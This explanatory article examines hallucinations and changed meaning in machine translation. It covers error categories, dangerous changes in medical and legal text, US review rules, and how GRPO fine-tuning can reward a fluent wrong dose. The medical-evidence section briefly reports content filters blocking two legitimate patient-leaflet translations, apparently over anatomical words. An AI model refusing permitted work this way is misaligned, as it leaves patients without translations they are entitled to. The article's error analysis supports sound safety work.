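# Hallucination and changed meaning in machine translation after reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and how to detect it

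## How a fluent translation can say something different

Machine translation automatically converts text in one language, the source, into text in another, the output. Neural networks have done most of it since the late 2010s. The early ones were small models built only to translate, but large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators that translate on instruction, now do a growing share. Their output usually reads like the work of a competent writer, but it can still contain content errors. A content error is any difference in meaning between the source and the output, as opposed to a fault of style or grammar. Many developers now finish training translation models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise an automatic quality score. If content errors barely lower that score, the training does little to prevent them.

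An invented German prescription includes the line "Frau Weber darf nicht mehr als 5 mg Warfarin pro Tag einnehmen." A correct English translation is "Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day." The outputs below are just as fluent.

| Output | Change |
|---|---|
| Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of heparin a day. | Swapped drug name |
| Ms Weber must not take more than 50 mg of warfarin a day. | Changed number |
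| Ms Weber may take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day. | Lost negation |
| Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day, in the evening. | Added detail |

A pharmacist might question the 50 mg, but nothing in the grammar or tone of the four translations would alert a reader who doesn't know German.

### Choosing the next word

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the prefix, which is the output written so far. This probability is P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the source and yₜ is the token at step t. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the prefix and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

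After "Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of warfarin a", the next word is almost certainly "day", even without the German source. But earlier in the sentence, after "must not take more than", almost any number would be fluent, and the 5 can come only from the source. So most of the sentence can be fluent with little help from the source, while fidelity depends on a few words (names, numbers, a "not") that the preceding English doesn't predict. If the source has too little influence on one of those words, the translation can be wrong and still be good English. The preceding English can also lead the model to add content. Dosing instructions often include a time of day, so a model trained on many of them may add one that isn't in the source.

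*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured how much an English–French model relies on the source sentence and how much on the prefix, the part of the translation already produced. It used layerwise relevance propagation, which divides the credit for each predicted token among all the input tokens, in shares that add up to one. The first token depends on the source alone because there is no prefix yet, and the source's share falls as the output grows. When the model was made to continue from random text unrelated to the source, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when the random text was a single token long.

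They connect this to exposure bias. In ordinary training a model always continues from a correct human prefix, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes when it has to continue from its own text in use. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations that the model produced and making the bad ones less likely. Voita and colleagues found that a model trained this way relied more on the source. Minimum risk training is closely related to reinforcement learning, so it is reasonable to argue that reinforcement learning should reduce content errors, at least when the score penalises them.

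The explanation that the prefix outweighs the source is probably too simple, though. Random prefixes are an artificial way to provoke hallucinations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, instead altered the source with misspellings, stray capitals and inserted words until an English–Chinese model produced unrelated text without a random prefix. The source's share of the influence on those outputs was slightly higher than in normal translations, but it was concentrated in a few source tokens, and the pattern stayed nearly the same from step to step instead of moving along the sentence as it normally does.

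Other evidence favours the original account. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that a model largely ignores the source while it hallucinates, although there too the experimenters triggered the hallucinations by altering the prefix. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) built a detector based on the percentage that the source contributes to a translation. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, say this kind of score easily separates detached hallucinations from other translations. A model's output can evidently become detached from its source in more than one way. All of these experiments concern outputs that abandon much of the source, so applying them to a translation with a single wrong dose is an extrapolation.

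LLMs may separate the two skills even more. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that they translate largely by reusing the mechanisms that predict text in a single language. On this account, the later half of the network turns abstract concepts into words, whatever language the concepts came from. If that is right, it could explain how warfarin becomes heparin in a translation. If the model carried over only the concept "blood thinner", it would still produce a fluent sentence, but might name the wrong drug.

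### Names for the errors

A hallucination is output content that the source does not support, from a detail such as "in the evening" to a whole unrelated sentence. An omission is source content that is missing from the output. The third output in the table drops one German word, "nicht", and turns a limit into a permission, so the size of an omission is a poor guide to its effect. A mistranslation renders an identifiable piece of the source incorrectly, for example by changing 5 to 50.

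Heparin appears nowhere in the prescription, so a strict reader could call the swapped drug a hallucination. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) classes a wrong name as a mistranslation, because it stands in for something that is in the source. This convention is more practical for testing a model, since a checker can compare a mistranslated name with its counterpart in the source but has to find an addition by looking for words that have no counterpart. Any of these errors becomes critical when it could cause harm, as a changed dose or a lost "not" can.

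Semantic drift is a gradual shift, as fine-tuning proceeds, in what a model's outputs mean relative to their sources, while fluency and score hold steady or rise. Suppose a model translates "darf nicht" as "must not" before fine-tuning, "should not" halfway through and "need not" at the end. Each version reads well, so only a comparison across stages reveals the shift. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala–English translation, uses the term differently, for a fluent change of meaning within a single sentence.

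### From unrelated text to plausible additions

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) introduced the word "hallucination" to the field in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which later papers cite as Lee et al. They used it to mean output "completely untethered from the source material", and a simple search found examples in many common translation model designs. The usual search was to change the source slightly, for instance by adding a stray word at the front, and check whether the translation collapsed.

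*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) calls such failures hallucinations under perturbation and distinguishes them from natural hallucinations, which arise from unaltered input. It divides natural hallucinations into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one of the paper's models translated a German sentence about inspections as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats a phrase over and over.

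The researchers traced both main categories of hallucination to the training data. When they added a common word to the start of the 100 training sentences their models had memorised most strongly, 51 produced hallucinations, compared with one of 100 random training sentences. Natural hallucinations came from mismatched sentence pairs. When the researchers added about 21,000 of these to a corpus of 160,000 good pairs, the pattern of the mismatches affected the kind of hallucinations the models produced.

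In 2022 Guerreiro and colleagues looked for hallucinations without deliberately provoking them. From about 1.3 million German–English translations, they selected suspicious ones with a range of detectors and had professional translators annotate 3,415. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had lesser errors and 294 were hallucinations. Many fluent hallucinations were still partly related to the source, so they distinguished strongly detached from fully detached ones. In a strongly detached example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.

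Their definition of hallucination is narrow and leaves out omissions and wrong names. By that standard, three of the four outputs for Ms Weber contain ordinary translation errors, and the fourth, which adds a few words, fits none of the classes well. The hallucination rates of 0.2 to 2% that they quote from earlier work are therefore almost no help in estimating how often a model alters a dose.

LLMs receive translation as an instruction, so they can fail to follow the instruction as well as mistranslate the text. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, its failures under perturbation were mostly output in the wrong language, surplus text and failed attempts to translate. It produced none of the oscillating characters that older models often did. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures for its benchmark, HalloMTBench. Instruction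 detachment covers text left untranslated and text in the wrong language, such as Chinese where the prompt asked for Japanese. Source detachment covers repetition and extraneous additions. In one example, the translation of a sentence about buying a set-top box adds that the buyer got it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) widens the term further by counting refusals and irrelevant text as hallucinations. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports a related failure. Annotators checked 650 outputs from 13 models that were asked to translate English questions into Korean, and found errors in 459. The most common error, in 308 outputs, was a response unrelated to translation, such as an answer to the question. The next most common was a wrong name, in 266 outputs.

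Readers of the target language spot most answers, refusals and wrong-language text at once, but plausible additions are harder to notice. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, added a class for these additions in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026). They call it "minimally detached" output, which is fluent and largely correct except for a couple of words. In their example, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" was translated into Dutch with "North Korea's" inserted. The guess may well be right, but it could still do damage in a diplomatic text. The provider's own quality model rated some outputs with surplus content as good where human annotators had marked them only adequate. Detection is difficult partly because human translators also add words legitimately, for example when they spell out an acronym, so an unmatched word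 doesn't prove an error.

The older kinds of hallucination still occur in some languages. Wu and colleagues found rates near zero for leading LLMs on long-standing hallucination test sets, but those sets contain failures of older models, mostly in well-resourced languages. Rates depend heavily on how much training data a language pair has. In the 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues, three sizes of M2M, a family of dedicated multilingual models, hallucinated in 11 to 15% of translations on average for English paired with low-resource languages, and in at most 0.025% for high-resource ones. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested LLMs on languages that include Dinka and Kanuri, both spoken in Africa. For these two, hallucinations were prevalent in every model, and in many cases the models invented the entire output for medical conversation.

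### Training and scoring

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example translations. The developer shows the model a source text with a good translation and adjusts the model to make each token of that translation more likely. The model learns to imitate these examples, and it learns their mistakes as readily as the rest.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a translation model without reference translations to copy. The model produces a translation, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring translations more likely. Preference optimisation is a related method that learns from pairs of a better and a worse translation. It needs less computation because it doesn't sample and score new outputs at every step. In both methods, the judgements of quality often come from a program rather than a person. One paper in the *Proceedings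 of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces a variant of preference optimisation that uses an automatic quality model in place of human preferences.

Such scores come in two main types. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human translation of the same source, either by counting shared words and characters or by using a neural network trained on human ratings. Quality estimation (QE) uses only the source and the output, so it can be used on new text that has no human translation.

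The human evaluation uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators mark each error in a translation, classify it and weight it by severity, so a lower total is better.

Precision and recall measure how well a check finds bad translations. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong translations that the check flags. In the 2022 data of Guerreiro and colleagues, a simple test for repeated phrases flagged 32 translations, all of them oscillatory hallucinations, so its precision was 100%. The data contained 86 such hallucinations, so its recall was only 37%. A hospital that screens translated prescriptions needs recall most, because a missed overdose does more harm than a false alarm. It also needs precision, because reviewers who see too many false alarms stop looking closely.

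### Why rare errors matter more now

For most of the history of machine translation, human reference translations set the upper limit on quality. That has changed at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers have professionals score the human references by MQM alongside the machine outputs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that a human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the four references, which covered three pairs, ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th, and the best system in each pair outscored them. Across the three years, between 19 and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

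The field has begun to adjust its evaluations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". WMT (2026) announced that any references in its 2026 metrics task will be machine output edited by people or selected by software.

A system can beat a human translator on average and still be dangerous to use, because rare errors barely change an average. Suppose a major error gets 5 penalty points and a clumsy phrase gets 1. In a test set of 1,000 sentences, one translation that multiplies a drug dose by ten adds 0.005 to the mean penalty per sentence, which is less than six clumsy phrases add. A developer who fixes six clumsy phrases but introduces the dose error will therefore see the mean penalty fall.

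*Towards English* (2026) examines the translation of legal text between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. It checked 842 mentions of parties, places, case numbers and similar items that the human reference copies word for word. The fine-tuned model reproduced 814 of them exactly, altered 15 and dropped 13. One alteration turned "District Councils" into "District Council", which can make the text refer to a different body. An accuracy of 96.7% is good by most standards, but it means that about one item in thirty was wrong or missing.

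## Deciding which changes are dangerous in medical and legal text

If a model correctly translates 96.7% of the names in a set of court papers, the remaining errors could be harmless or disastrous, depending on which names are wrong. Before running any tests, a tester therefore needs a written list of what must not change. Without one, the tester may be tempted to dismiss errors after seeing them. The list also shows which checks are worth building, because a program that compares numbers won't detect a missing "unless".

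### Five categories from WMT

In 2021 WMT ran a task on detecting critical errors, and its five categories are a good first draft of a list of dangerous changes. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* gives the instructions for the professional translators who labelled the data. They compared each source with its machine translation and looked for deviations in toxicity (hate, violence or profanity), health or safety, named entities, sentiment or negation, and numbers, including dates, times and units. It rarely matters whether the model added the content, dropped it or mistranslated it. The examples below are fictional, and each gives the meaning of the source, then the meaning of the output.

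| Category | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "Voices tell him to hurt his mother" → "Voices tell him to help his mother" | "He said he would burn my house down" → "He said he would leave my house" |
| Health or safety | "Rinse the wound with boiled, cooled water" → "Rinse the wound with boiling water" | "Shut off the gas before the inspection" → "Turn on the gas before the inspection" |
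| Named entities | "hydroxyzine" → "hydralazine" | "born in Niger" → "born in Nigeria" |
| Sentiment or negation | "He cannot tolerate penicillin" → "He can tolerate penicillin" | "I did not see a knife" → "I saw a knife" |
| Numbers and units | "0.5 ml" → "5 ml" | "Appeal within 14 days" → "Appeal within 40 days" |

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so a few letters separate two unrelated treatments.

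Toxicity errors matter in hospitals and courts too, although many of Specia's examples read like online comments. Specia counts removing abuse as an error, as well as adding it, and removal is the greater worry in testimony or a psychiatric note. For example, a translation of testimony should keep any threat the witness quotes.

Safety errors are also judged against the source. One of Specia's source sentences says that it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night. A translation that repeats this advice contains no critical error, because the risk was already in the source. By the same reasoning, a faithful translation of a prescription with the wrong dose keeps the wrong dose. A reviewer who spots it should call the prescriber, but testers should mark a content error if the model silently corrects the dose.

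Specia accepts "32 Fahrenheit" for "0 Celsius", since the temperature is the same, but not "20 miles" for "20 kilometers". Accepting correct conversions is sensible for a weather report, but a hospital may want to forbid them in doses, because a patient who reads "one teaspoon" instead of "5 ml" may measure the dose with a kitchen spoon.

The WMT task needed only a yes-or-no answer for each sentence, and the automatic classifiers tested in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) give the same kind of answer. A hospital or law firm should keep the categories separate, because they need different reviewers. A pharmacist can often settle a doubtful drug name, but checking whether a translation has softened a threat takes someone who knows both languages well.

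### What the categories miss

Health or safety is the only one of the five categories that depends on what could happen to the reader. There is no equivalent category for legal harm, although a mistranslation can cause someone to lose an appeal, a home or custody of a child. For example, if "The landlord must repair the roof" becomes "The tenant must repair the roof", the duty moves to the other party, even though no name, number or negation has changed and nobody is in physical danger.

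A translation can also drop a condition, which is equally hard to notice. "You may stay in the flat if you pay the arrears" might become "You may stay in the flat". Changed deadlines are even harder to detect, because the number can stay the same while the starting point changes. If "within 14 days of receiving this letter" becomes "within 14 days of the hearing", a program that only checks for "14" will miss the error.

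Specia also lists changes that translators should not mark as critical, but several would be risky in testimony or clinical advice. One is translating "I never said this" as "I did not say this". In a witness statement, a similar change could narrow a denial of ever having met someone to a denial of meeting him on a single evening. Another is "We have just noticed this" for "Just noticed this". In a confession, changing "I" to "we" brings in a second person. Specia also accepts "I would recommend" for "I would strongly recommend", but clinical guidelines often distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones.

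Names and dates need stricter rules too. Specia accepts a partly correct name if the reader can still tell who or what it refers to. In the Mizo legal test, "District Councils" became "District Council", which might pass under that rule although it can refer to a different body. Specia also excuses breaches of local formatting conventions that don't change the meaning. But the format of an all-digit date can change the meaning, because a British reader takes 04/05/2026 as 4 May and an American reader takes it as 5 April.

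So at least four things belong on the list besides the WMT categories:

- who does what to whom
- conditions and exceptions
- the event from which a deadline runs
- the strength of a duty ("must", "should" or "may")

Specia already treats changes in certainty as critical, such as translating "possibly" as "with certainty". A translation should not turn a possible fracture in a radiology report into a diagnosis.

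The rest depends on the document. For a discharge sheet, a clinician would probably add how to take each drug, how often and for how long, which old medicines to stop, and which symptoms should bring the patient back to hospital. For an asylum statement, a lawyer would add the order of events and how the applicant knows about each one, because "I saw the soldiers" and "I heard about the soldiers" are different kinds of evidence.

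Rare technical terms also belong on the list of things to check. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations and converted them into scores out of 100. The average was 95.2 for a work of medical philosophy and 79.9 for a book of drug recipes. Two recipe passages packed with rare terms produced catastrophic failures, while the other recipe passages scored within four points of the philosophical work. Term rarity predicted failure almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.97. This result may not hold for modern medical texts, and 20 passages is a small sample. But a tester can easily copy the method by counting how often each term occurs in a large collection of texts in the source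 language and adding the rarest ones to the list.

### Evidence from medical translation

Machine translation is already common enough in medicine for these choices to matter. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of US physicians were using AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year. It also cites evidence that medical errors are more likely to physically harm patients with limited English. That evidence concerns language barriers in general rather than machine translation, but these are the patients who would receive the translations.

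Most early clinical tests evaluated Google Translate. In *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the trade publication Slator cites a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency rooms as evidence that machine translation was still unfit for some medical situations. In 2024 Brewster and colleagues published a comparison of ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translation, using discharge instructions for children. According to Anyaegbuna and colleagues, both systems performed about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole they made significantly more clinically important errors, a problem that a hospital testing only Spanish would have missed.

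The 2026 study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues is broader and more optimistic. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated 22 patient leaflets, half about vaccines and half about cancer, from English into eight languages, including Haitian Creole and Tagalog. Each model then translated its own output back into English. The researchers compared the back-translations with the originals using LaBSE, a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning, normally from 0 to 1, and treated scores above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning.

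Of the 704 planned translations, the models completed 702. Content filters stopped the other two, probably because of anatomical or disease-related words. Average similarity ranged from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and the four high-resource ones 0.948, a difference that was not statistically significant. To check whether models were undoing their own mistakes, the researchers had different models do the back-translation, and the average score barely changed.

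The researchers conclude that current LLMs reliably preserve medical meaning in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but some of their results are less reassuring. Measured against professional translations with COMET, a neural reference-based metric, the LLM translations scored 0.879 for high-resource languages and 0.837 for low-resource ones, a significant difference. Agreement between the four models was lowest in Haitian Creole. The type of leaflet also mattered far more than the language group. Cancer leaflets averaged 0.984 in the back-translation test, while vaccine leaflets averaged 0.919.

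The larger problem is that Anyaegbuna and colleagues measured overall similarity and did not count harmful errors, whereas Brewster and colleagues had looked for clinically significant ones. Anyaegbuna's team acknowledges that its similarity scores may miss invented doses and reversals such as "take" for "do not take". A leaflet with one such reversal could easily stay above 0.90 because the rest of its text would still match.

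The material also differed. Public leaflets are the same for every patient, whereas a discharge sheet contains one patient's drugs, doses and appointments. The models may also have seen the leaflets in training. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the sentences, which made no significant difference in 83% of the combinations of model and language. For a hospital that wants to translate discharge sheets, the 2024 comparison remains the more relevant warning, even though its models are old and newer ones may well have improved in Haitian Creole, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also say that their data cannot justify relaxing human review.

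### When the law requires a human translator

In the United States, that review is a legal duty for health programmes that receive federal money. The rule is section 92.201 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears under the heading *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

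- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A discharge sheet with drug doses arguably meets all three conditions. The rule sets no acceptable error rate and does not exempt models that do well in tests.

Slator reported on an earlier version of this duty, under which a provider could use automatic translation for written documents only if a qualified translator checked and edited the result. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conceded at the time that some translation technologies could cause "very serious misunderstandings" in medical documents. The current wording is narrower and does not rule out unreviewed machine translation of simple, low-stakes text.

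That wording was in force on 20 July 2026. A federal court left it in place in October 2025 when it struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The court voided those parts only so far as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.201, and confirms that the others remain in force. On 1 June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the regulation's protections against national-origin discrimination, the usual legal basis for language access.

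KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published in October, covers a new HHS rule under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. HHS will no longer establish discrimination under that law by showing disparate impact, which is a policy's unequal effect on different groups, whatever its intention. Section 92.201 explicitly requires review, so a patient shouldn't need to prove disparate impact to show that a hospital skipped it. The new rule could still make it harder to challenge poor language services on broader grounds.

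Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that a strict review rule may leave some patients with no translation at all, because qualified translators are scarce for some languages. A Haitian Creole speaker who goes home with an English discharge sheet is in danger too. HHS guidance from October 2024, which they quote, partly addresses this by letting a provider use a machine translation first in "exigent circumstances", provided that a qualified translator checks it "as soon as practicable". This is a reasonable compromise for an emergency, but the patient may act on a wrong dose before the check.

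Section 92.201 covers only health programmes, so courts, police forces and immigration offices can't use it as their standard. Recent federal policy favours more machine translation. President Trump's Executive Order 14224 of March 2025 declared English the official language of the United States. According to Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025), the Justice Department then directed agencies to use AI and machine translation to reduce the cost of manual translation. It also told them to label translated material with a disclaimer that English is the official language, which doesn't help a reader find errors such as a wrong date.

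The order and the guidance bind only federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that they do not change the duties of organisations that receive federal funds, such as state and local health departments. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* concludes that health care providers must still offer language services.

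### Block, review or accept

Once the list exists, each kind of change needs a consequence. The obvious method is to give worse errors more penalty points. But an average can hide a rare dose error, as the earlier example showed, and even a very heavy penalty doesn't fully solve that. Zainaldin and colleagues use standard MQM weights of 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. They then adjust for length:

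Score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

Any score that averages errors over length can pass a translation with a dangerous error if the text is long enough. A 200-word discharge sheet that is perfect except for one critical error, a tenfold overdose, scores 100 − 100 × 25/200, or 87.5. Zainaldin and colleagues, who chose their thresholds for readers of Galen rather than for patients, award a "low pass" from 87 and a "high pass" from 95, so the sheet would get a low pass. A 500-word letter with the same single error would score exactly 95 and get a high pass.

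A dangerous change should therefore prevent a translation's release, however well the rest of the document scores. In the table below, "block" means the output must not reach the reader until someone has corrected it. "Review" means a qualified translator must compare the passage with the source before release, and "accept" means the wording can stay as it is. The last two rows cover the main gaps in the WMT categories.

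| What changed | Block | Review | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A threat disappears, or the output adds an insult | "I'll make you pay" → "I'll get even with you" | An insult stays equally strong in different words |
| Health or safety | "boiled, cooled water" → "boiling water" | "Rest for a few days" → "Rest for several days" | "Read this carefully" → "Read this with care" |
| Named entities | "hydroxyzine" → "hydralazine" | "District Councils" → "District Council" | "John Smith" → "john smith" |
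| Sentiment or negation | "cannot tolerate" → "can tolerate" | "I never met him" → "I did not meet him" | "not permitted" → "forbidden" |
| Numbers and units | "0.5 ml" → "5 ml" | "38 °C" → "100.4 °F" | "two tablets" → "2 tablets" |
| Who does what | "The landlord must repair the roof" → "The tenant must repair the roof" | "The officer took my passport" → "My passport was taken" | "The court will write to you" → "You will get a letter from the court" |
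| Conditions, deadlines and duties | "within 14 days of receiving this letter" → "within 14 days of the hearing" | "You must bring your passport" → "Please bring your passport" | "If you miss a dose, call us" → "Call us if you miss a dose" |

Marking a difference "accept" means only that the translator should leave it alone. A health programme covered by section 92.201 must still have critical texts reviewed.

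The middle column will need adjusting for each kind of document. Mistranslating "I did not meet him" may be harmless in a letter about a missed appointment but decisive in a murder trial. A practical way to set the limits is to first apply the table to a few dozen professional translations. If the table blocks many that experienced translators consider sound, the rules are too strict.

Of the four outputs for Ms Weber, the swapped drug, the 50 mg and the lost negation clearly belong in the first column. The added "in the evening" is harder to place. It doesn't change the drug or the daily limit, and many patients take warfarin in the evening, but the doctor didn't write it. That output should go to review, where a translator would delete the phrase.

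## How reinforcement learning changes a translation model

A hospital can block a translation that changes 5 mg of warfarin to 50 mg, but it would be better if the model stopped making such errors. Reinforcement learning could in principle achieve this because it trains the model on its own translations, including its errors, but the result depends largely on the reward.

### The quantity that training raises

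Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward the model would earn if it translated every source many times:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where y is drawn from π_θ(y | x)

Here x is a source, y is a complete translation of it, and R(x, y) is the reward for that translation. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those parameters translates x as y, and E means the average over sources and translations. The π stands for "policy", which is what papers on reinforcement learning call the model.

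*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with a source that has only three possible translations. The paper minimises losses, which become rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 when their signs are reversed. A model that produces the three translations with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the expected reward to 0.83 without changing the set of possible translations.

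The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so training doesn't require a formula for how the reward responds to small changes in the model. Any program that returns a number can serve as the reward, including one that checks doses.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to raise the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. In each step the model translates the same source several times, picking tokens partly at random so that the outputs differ. The scoring program rates each output, and the training software compares each reward with the others in the group:

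Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

G is the number of translations in the group, Rᵢ is the reward of translation i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Aᵢ is the advantage of translation i. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

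Suppose a model produces four translations of the instruction that Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day. The scores below are invented.

| Output | Quality | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intake of more than 5 mg of warfarin per day is not permitted to Ms Weber. | Correct, stilted | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Ms Weber must not take more than 50 mg of warfarin a day. | Fluent, wrong dose | 0.86 | +0.97 |
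| Ms Weber must not take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day. | Fluent, correct | 0.84 | +0.65 |
| Ms Weber may take more than 5 mg of warfarin a day. | "Not" dropped | 0.70 | −1.62 |

The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.062, so the translation with the tenfold overdose gets an advantage of 0.06 / 0.062, or about +0.97. Training therefore reinforces it the most of the four. The stilted but safe translation has an advantage of zero, so training does not reinforce it.

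When the reward covers a whole sentence, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, as *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026) explains. The "50" therefore gets as much credit as the fluent words around it. The second and third outputs are identical up to the dose, where "50" has an advantage of +0.97 and "5" has +0.65. Both advantages are positive, but raising the probability of one number lowers the probability of the other. If the model was equally likely to write either, this step would make "50" more likely and "5" less likely.

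A single training step changes the model very little. If the gap of 0.02 between the two fluent outputs is noise, the correct dose will score higher in other groups and the pushes will roughly cancel out, leaving the model neither more nor less likely to produce the overdose. It is worse if the scoring program consistently rates some kind of wrong translation slightly higher, because thousands of small pushes in the same direction add up.

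### Adding a penalty for the wrong number

A developer could add a program that compares the numbers in the source and the output and subtracts 0.3 from the reward if they differ. The translation with the overdose then scores 0.56 instead of 0.86. The next table shows the advantages recomputed with this penalty, and then with a second penalty of 0.3 for a missing "not".

| Output | Score alone | Number penalty | Number and negation penalties |
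|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stilted | 0.00 | +0.69 | +0.83 |
| Fluent, wrong dose | +0.97 | −1.53 | −0.50 |
| Fluent, correct | +0.65 | +1.06 | +1.06 |
| "Not" dropped | −1.62 | −0.23 | −1.39 |

The number penalty works as intended, and both safe translations now get a positive push. But the push against the dropped "not" shrinks from −1.62 to −0.23, although its reward is still 0.70. The penalty lowered the group's mean and widened its spread, so 0.70 is now fewer standard deviations below the mean. A developer who adds a check for one kind of critical error should test the others again, since the new penalty may have weakened the pressure against them.

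The penalty also works only if the outputs differ. If all four say 50 mg, subtracting 0.3 from each leaves every advantage unchanged.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward that may mean nothing. Rewards of 0.800, 0.806, 0.804 and 0.790 would give the same advantages as the original four, even though the differences are ten times smaller. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, attribute a collapse in Tibetan to this effect. They trained NLLB-200, a dedicated multilingual translation model, on the average of two scores that need no reference. In a short run, Tibetan gained 3.01 points on chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words an output shares with a reference. In a run of 10,000 steps, the rewards within each group became nearly identical, tiny differences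 caused large updates, and the chrF++ score fell below 2 out of 100. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes removing sources whose translations all score about the same as a precaution.

### Limiting the distance from the starting model

GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways. The first, clipping, compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model produced the samples. Clipping usually allows a change of about 20% in either direction. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective until the model draws new samples. The limit then applies relative to the new probabilities, so clipping slows the model's change but doesn't cap the total.

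The second brake, the KL penalty, does limit the total distance. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training maximises

(clipped advantage term) − β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the supervised model from which training began. D_KL measures how far the current model π_θ has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance at each token as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two agree. It is 0.19 when the current model has doubled the probability and 1.40 when it has raised it tenfold.

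The KL penalty measures changes in probability, not in meaning. Suppose training raises the probability of "50" from 2% to 20% and changes nothing else in a 15-token sentence. The KL estimate is 1.40 at that token but only about 0.09 when averaged over the sentence. With a β of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.004, while advantages are typically around 1. Rewriting the whole sentence in a new style could easily incur a larger penalty. The penalty also favors the starting model's behavior whether it was right or wrong, so it helps preserve a correct dose but makes a wrong one harder to correct.

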